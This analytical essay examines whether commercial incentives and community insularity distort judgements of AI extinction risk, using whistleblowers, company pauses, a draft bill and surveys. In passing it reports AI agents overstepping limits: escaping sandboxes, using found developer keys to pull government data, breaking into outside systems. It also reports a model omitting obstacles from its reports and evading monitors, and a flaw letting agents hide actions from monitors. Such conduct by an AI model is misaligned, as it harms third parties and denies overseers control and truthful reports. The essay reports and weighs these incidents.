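For years, former OpenAI employees risked losing money if they criticised the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned. Those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

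Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign an exit agreement. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he was one of eight people known for safety concerns who left the company within a few months. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Because of the exit agreements, the silence of former staff before May 2024 was poor evidence that they were satisfied, though the agreements don't show that OpenAI's staff misjudged the risk.

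The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who criticised them over risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

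Far more people heard about Coxon's resignation in September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, whose value his warning could have raised or lowered. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

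Coxon's testimony is more useful on what he saw. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. This is a direct account of motivated reasoning about rivals rather than the technology. In his resignation post, most of which appears in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose careful words in public to sound reasonable. If he is right, commercial pressure makes them sound less worried in public than they are.

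Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so its employees can evidently say alarming things in public.

It is less clear how many employees feel able to speak openly about the risks. In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI and campaigns about it, released interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz notes that such interviews come mostly from former employees. He says that current ones face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, particularly at Anthropic. The sample is not random, because Palisade has a firm view on extinction and recorded people who were willing to discuss it.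 The interviews can show that some well-informed people are frightened, but not how common that is. Resignations have also come from less expected places. Robert O'Callahan, for example, left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October has probably made staff more cautious. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believes he was dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI replied that an investigation had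 found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

An outsider can't tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and the researchers have an interest in protecting their reputations. But Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three researchers as fearing that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired will tend to avoid all similar ones.

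### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

In October 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that the warnings are not a scheme to raise share prices, distract from present harms or win favourable rules. His reasons were that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots "would be incredibly dumb".

Alexander's case for the first step rests partly on Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, whose exact results are disputed, and partly on individuals. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade and, as Alexander says in the same passage, left in 2023 to speak about the danger. The mistake barely weakens the argument. If Google's money biased Hinton, it should have made him more reassuring,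 and he gave up his job to give the warning. His warning is therefore, if anything, better evidence of sincerity than a warning from a professor with nothing to lose.

Even if the companies didn't invent the fear, they could still exploit it, as a drug company can exaggerate a disease that independent doctors also consider serious. Alexander also claims that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees. He would need a survey comparing the three groups to support this, and he doesn't cite one.

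The historical evidence in the second step is strong. In 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk was warning about AI in 2014, and soon afterwards agreed to give $10 million to safety research. These statements are very hard to explain as marketing, because the companies they would have promoted did not exist yet.

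But money can later distort a belief that was sincere in 2015, and it may bias a different belief instead. Many people worried about AI a decade ago. The ones who now run frontier companies are those who concluded that they should build it themselves, and that conclusion has made them extremely rich. In March 2023, Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He had registered his own AI company earlier that month. His fear of AI may have been genuine, but it didn't stop him from competing to build it.

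Alexander's own history of OpenAI includes an example of commercial pressure. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of AI developers under an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that whatever he said, Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory of a colleague he disagreed with, but it fits what happened afterwards, when Amodei and others left to found Anthropic and added a competitor to the race they had wanted to prevent.

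As for the third step, if the warnings were a plan to get friendly regulation, the plan has gone badly so far. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Senators at a hearing on rogue AI discussed making companies more liable for harm, and one asked whether they should outlaw AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz adds that a company using extinction as marketing would be unlikely to discourage its employees from talking about it. These are good arguments against a deliberate plot, but people sometimes attempt foolish plots, and commercial pressures could bias builders without anyone planning it.

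Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the evaluators who would oversee AI companies under Amodei's proposals belong to a network that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' friends and relatives have funded. Anthropic had just listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The network is real, and its members' ties to Anthropic are a good reason to want some evaluators from outside it, but they don't suggest that AI is safe. If the evaluators would be too friendly, as the critics say, they would probably pass dangerous models.

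### Promises, pauses and delays

Companies' decisions are harder to fake than their statements because decisions require giving something up. The record is mixed, even within one company, which abandoned a promise but also accepted expensive delays.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it no longer committed to pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, later included this change in a list of nine reasons to doubt the company. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes both Calvin's list and Amodei's reply.

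The condition may never be met. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had decided AI was safer, and in September Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's estimate of the danger stayed high while its commitment to act on that estimate weakened, as one would expect of a company that understands the risk but faces competition.

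In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists decisions that he says put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage. The company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better protection against hacking, and he thinks it lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own as more permissive. It refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. In November he said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

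Amodei admits that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each of these. Mowshowitz doesn't think they were schemes, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The six-week delay is particularly awkward for both sides. Anthropic slowed down a few months after deleting the rule that might have required it to, so dropping the pledge did not mean it would never stop. But with a pledge, outsiders could have said in advance when it ought to stop, whereas now they learn about a delay when the company announces one.

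OpenAI's pauses in training each followed an accident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

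In between, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The pause led to repairs, but it also showed that OpenAI had been training powerful agents behind defences that those agents could break, even after an earlier pause that was supposed to have dealt with the problem. On this occasion, OpenAI had been worse at judging when it needed to stop than at resisting the incentives to carry on.

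In a pilot review, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this claim.

OpenAI has been slower to disclose incidents than to pause training after them. On 25 September it revealed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents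 probed US government sites* that neither case appeared to expose anything private. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The delay looks bad, and if OpenAI knew about the incidents and waited, it made a choice about its reputation. But it was searching back through an enormous amount of agent activity, and may have found some incidents only weeks after they happened. That would mean it had been running agents it could not properly watch, which would be more worrying for safety but less damning about its motives.

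Anthropic is a clearer case of a company interpreting evidence in its own favour. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this claim, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the letter better. The test environment was misconfigured, but a model that breaks into outsiders' systems under those conditions may also have something wrong with it. A company with less to lose would probably have mentioned both explanations.

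In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This seems at first to be the best evidence of restraint. But on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

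OpenAI's own test results, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show no clear improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. To its credit, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and published these findings. The new model may also be much better than GPT-6.1, the one OpenAI shelved, since these results compare it with GPT-6. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly over honest reporting to the user, and by this measure its replacement was worse than GPT-6. The seven-week delay cost OpenAI money, but it is much less certain whether OpenAI used the time to solve the problem or to become comfortable with it.

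### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The disaster would have to result from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce Department officials would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. Independent evaluators would assess the companies, which could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The law would override state rules on publishing risks, auditing and reporting incidents.

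Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, adds that a court order would expire after 45 days, when the government would have to prove its case again. He thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic had lobbied against an earlier attempt to override state AI laws. As recently as June 2026, the company had said that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

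Lawyers disagreed about Anthropic's draft AI bill. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan calling it "astonishingly bad" and Charlie Bullock calling it "pretty reasonable", though weaker in important ways than a bill already before the House of Representatives. Bullock also saw an innocent reason for the weakness, since a company that doesn't trust the president would not want officials to have broad powers to shut it down. Anthropic had cause for concern, because the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

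Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that members of Congress with deep reservations about regulation would want some limit on the states in return. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and promised to revise the language on states. The draft let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz calls this a big improvement on earlier rules, but he still thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Wiblin finds the fear of political abuse understandable, but says a simple remedy would be to let state attorneys general petition the court too.

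The draft looks much more like an attempt to protect Anthropic's freedom to act than an attempt to use regulation against smaller rivals. A company trying to hold back smaller rivals would want tough rules that it alone could afford. Anthropic did ask for paid evaluators, which favour large firms, but it also wanted the power to stop AI to be so hard to use that its most reckless competitor would be nearly as safe from it as Anthropic itself. A company that feared a hostile government would write much the same draft, so we can't tell from the text how much of the motive was commercial. The draft does show that Anthropic's leaders were less willing to let anyone else stop AI than their warnings about its dangers would suggest.

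Amodei narrowed that gap on 30 November, when he published five principles for legislation. As Hot Air summarises them, companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step through an administrative process. He also proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would apply to the leading companies first.

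## Does distance from practice distort the safety community's judgements of risk?

Distance from practice is probably not the safety community's main source of error. Evan Hubinger works on frontier models at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while many of the superforecasters who give far lower figures have never trained a model. How people come to join the community, and whom they talk to afterwards, probably matters more. There is good evidence that worried people reinforce one another's views, but much less that this makes their estimates too high, because nobody knows the right estimate.

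### Who joins, who pays and who talks to whom

Recruitment favours certain views in the safety community, as it does at frontier companies. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists read the arguments about AI risk and 200 are convinced. If 50 of those 200 go into AI safety, along with 10 of the other 800, then 83% of the new field is convinced, compared with 20% of those who read the arguments. Agreement within the field would then be very weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments are.

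In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues follow an imaginary student along this route. She joins a campus group because she cares about ethics, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that forum members have posted. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people like her form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that these reinforce one another. For example, a donor might pay for research because of a forecast, and later forecasters might then cite that research.

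Their study is about how beliefs spread and doesn't test whether they are true. Epidemiologists also share funders, conferences and moral convictions, but they soon find out when they forecast an outbreak badly. Extinction estimates get no such feedback, so the approval of colleagues can easily take its place. According to Transformer, would-be members of the AI Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish, must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. That gives newcomers a reason to write things that members already find sensible.

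Funding also narrows the field. Coefficient Giving and a small circle of like-minded donors pay for much of the training that new researchers receive and for many of the organisations that hire them. This can affect what the field believes even if everyone is honest, because a researcher who decided that the risk was negligible would also have to conclude that her own grant should end. Relying on a few donors is also financially risky. Ahmed and colleagues describe the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed in 2022, before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

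Some evidence points the other way. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a $225,000 essay contest to test its own views on AI risk. Several of the winning essays argued for less worry, including one that put the probability of a particular kind of AI deception at under 1%. A donor that wanted only agreement would not have paid for these essays. But a single prize does not provide a lasting income, and it is probably much harder to make a living from doubting the risk than from studying it, at least within this network.

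Friendship may affect the community's judgement as much as money does. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier company. These ties help news travel quickly, but they make agreement less informative. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average opinion of n people is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. For 100 researchers and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent people. Nobody has measured the correlation among safety researchers. The same formula also applies to sceptics who read each other's newsletters and to the staff of a single company.

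Ahmed has since gone further. According to the description of a podcast interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community is driven by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. Her point about China fits some people at frontier companies, as Jacob Coxon observed at Anthropic. It fits the wider community less well, since many of its members want an agreement with China, and opponents of regulation often appeal to fear of China.

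### Outside the universities

Transformer's main complaint is that the community built its own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work, and so lost the scrutiny that universities provide. Researchers who talk only to their colleagues can easily miss mistakes that an outsider would notice. David Krueger, who studies AI risk at a university, asked safety researchers elsewhere why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy.

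This insularity has probably wasted some effort. Many young safety researchers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the rush "misguided" and attributes it to the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that the newcomers reinvent existing methods.

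Safety researchers reply that universities left them little choice. Most academics thought the subject was fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, considers far too slow for frontier AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. So many overworked reviewers pass papers to ChatGPT that a leading conference has formally condemned the practice.

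The reply explains why safety researchers left, but they still need critical readers who don't share their assumptions. Some organisations have done careful work without academic review. METR, for example, ran and published a trial showing that AI slowed programmers down, an awkward result for anyone predicting rapid progress. Universities have also become more welcoming as students have grown interested. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Some of these applicants may care more about a good career than about preventing a catastrophe, which might make the field less uniform.

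### Eight weeks of argument

If insularity were the main reason for the disagreement over extinction, getting the two sides to talk properly should reduce it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group were all domain experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study.

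Participants spent eight weeks estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse so severe that the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

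| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

At the end, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The estimates had moved only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

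Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

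A question can be informative for one person without bringing opponents together. In an illustration from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to 0.41%. If it does, her estimate more than triples to 3.37%, but that is still far below 20%.

Both groups also thought AI would probably become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups differed greatly on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group expected this by 2045, and the sceptics expected it in 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the worried group giving a 40% chance of at least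 one of several terrible outcomes from AI and the sceptics giving 30%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Differences in trust at each step compound quickly. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, giving each an 80% chance makes the catastrophe 33% likely, while giving each a 40% chance makes it 1% likely.

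Both groups also said that seeing their peers change their minds would be among the things most likely to change their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that people would mostly take this as a sign of new evidence rather than simply conform. That is reasonable for an individual, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may respond too slowly.

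The study was small, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that people chosen for their extreme views were bound to finish with extreme views. This selection explains why the gap was so wide at the start, and people with strong opinions may also be unusually hard to persuade. But 80 hours is far longer than most critics of AI safety will ever spend on the subject, so the result is good evidence that thoughtful people can know the arguments and still reject them. It can't show whether building AI would have changed anyone's mind, because most of the sceptics were professional generalists.

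The sceptics were also more worried than their median suggests. One of them commented on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed the problem was serious and neglected, and that "even a 0.1% to 1% risk is frighteningly high". Jensen Huang, who puts the risk at zero, would have been an outlier among them.

They also tended to think that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would be more persuasive than theory. The attack on Hugging Face came three years later. It may not be what they had in mind, because the agents misbehaved without fully escaping human control. Asking the same 22 people again would show how much the attack had changed their views.

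### What AI researchers answer

Most AI researchers belong neither to the safety community nor to a frontier company, so their views are a useful check on both. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has surveyed them four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate much of the progress people are now arguing about.

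Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes an AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people after it removed those it had invited by mistake. It asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

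Scott Alexander and Noah Smith reported such different results partly because Alexander cited this round, while Smith used answers from 2023, when the median was only 5%.

The low response rate is the obvious weakness. If everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation would have answered below 10%, only about 5% of all the researchers invited would answer 10% or more, rather than 51%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that median by answering in larger numbers.

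But if people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably doesn't reflect much expertise. Many of them may have picked a small round number. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, than in percentages. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but few have practised estimating probabilities this small.

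Wording also had a large effect on the survey's timelines. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their forecast for the automation of every occupation did not reach 50% until 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace's team does not fully understand the 56-year gap.

The extinction question also covers futures where everyone survives but people permanently lose control, so it would be wrong to report its result as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone.

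Researchers rank extinction below some other worries about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% regarded the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them, and only 3% put existential risk first. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, presents this as evidence that they aren't very concerned about it. But researchers can think there is a real chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts adds that the London survey's response rate was only 4%, though it is hardly a neutral judge of a rival survey.

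The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction isn't confined to one social network, but poor evidence for any particular percentage. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to, so the survey can't show whether building the most advanced models makes people more or less worried.

### Does knowing the arguments change minds?

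Safety advocates often suspect that sceptical experts just haven't read the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, partly supports this suspicion. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. This is one of the oldest ideas in the field and the basis of Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Still, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

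Field's result could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or equally that people who already worry go looking for the arguments. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Selection can produce large differences in estimates of risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some of the difference probably came from changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress, but most of the audience had presumably come because they were already concerned.

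Testing whether the arguments persuade people requires following the same people as they learn about them. Rosenberg and colleagues did this in the adversarial collaboration, and the sceptics barely changed their views. Field may still be right about experts who have never encountered the arguments, since the collaboration studied people willing to give up weeks of their time. Familiarity doesn't produce agreement among specialists either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities. They remained divided over whether AI that improves AI would lead to explosive growth in its abilities, although this was close to their own work. It is therefore fair to ask sceptics whether they have read the arguments, but not to assume that reading them would change their minds.

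### Numbers without a method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, go beyond criticising particular surveys. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody knows enough to forecast the risk of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no tested theory to calculate from, as there is for an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that anyone's judgement is reliable on this question. The 2022 tournament found no link between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so that accuracy doesn't provide the missing evidence.

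The adversarial collaboration supports them. One group compared AI with ordinary technological change, and the other compared it with the arrival of humans among large animals. Neither comparison is obviously right, and the choice between them helped produce estimates that differed by a factor of more than 160. The experts may know far more than most people about how models are trained, but that knowledge doesn't settle which comparison to use.

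Even if no sound method supports an estimate of 10%, the risk isn't necessarily small, because an estimate of zero would be just as unsupported. Governments and companies must also decide what to do in the meantime, and even carrying on as before depends on some guess about the danger. AI Impacts uses this argument to defend its survey, saying that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

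Whether the exact level of risk matters to a decision depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a society values preventing extinction at $1 million for each of 8 billion people, or $8,000 trillion, and is considering a policy that would halve the risk. If the policy costs $1 trillion, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.025%. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration would support it, since even the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12%. If it costs $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output, the risk must be above 2.5%, and only the worried group would support it.

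The figures are invented, and ignoring future generations makes the threshold higher than some philosophers would accept. But the example shows that Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest when applied to drastic policies. People can agree on cheap precautions, such as testing models and reporting incidents, without agreeing on a probability. A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify with an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 100. The calculation also assumes that the policy works. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that trying to keep AI in a few trusted hands could make society more fragile. If so, a larger risk would not automatically justify a stronger policy.

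### Could anyone stop?

Critics who accuse the safety community of ignoring real constraints usually mean its plans for a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international treaty to prevent the development of superhuman AI. In March 2026, protesters outside Anthropic's office made the more modest demand that company leaders promise to pause if everyone else did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. It calls a treaty "relatively unattainable", given the money AI companies can spend and the damage the Trump administration has done to American influence abroad.

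The community caused some of its own political problems. For years it preferred private conversations with officials and executives to public campaigning, partly because it feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. This made the movement easy to portray as a conspiracy, though it may have seemed sensible to insiders. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, told McLean that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same outcomes as "deliberate power-seeking".

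Safety advocates still disagree about what to do instead. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement because he thinks popular causes, such as stopping new data centres, would push extinction off the agenda and damage experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever is organised. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI, which supports some of Leicht's fears. But a cause that ranks last is unlikely to win on its own, so the poll also gives McCoy a reason to look for allies.

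By September 2026 slowing down had become much more respectable. Dario Amodei called for it and Sam Altman agreed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which most of the American national security professionals who took part thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, but the respondents are familiar with rivalry between states through their work. Anyone who dismissed a slowdown in March as a fantasy of people who don't understand politics was too confident.

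AI researchers are less united. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower progress and 29% the current pace. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

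Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction at about one in two, thinks AI companies exaggerate their need for coordination. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that they could simply stop on their own. They could, but stopping alone might achieve little directly. If a company with a one-month lead stops, it delays the most advanced AI by only about a month, because its rivals then reach the same point. Stopping might still do more good by persuading governments to act or by taking talented people out of the race, though nobody knows how much.

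A joint pause would avoid this problem, and scientists have managed one before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely observed it until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But the halt covered only some experiments, lasted less than a year and came before there was a biotechnology industry to lose money from it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's six-week delay show that frontier companies can also stop some work for a few weeks. A global halt lasting years would need governments to inspect data centres in countries that distrust each other, and it would have to continue even after someone was suspected of cheating.

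## How can someone without technical training judge whom to believe?

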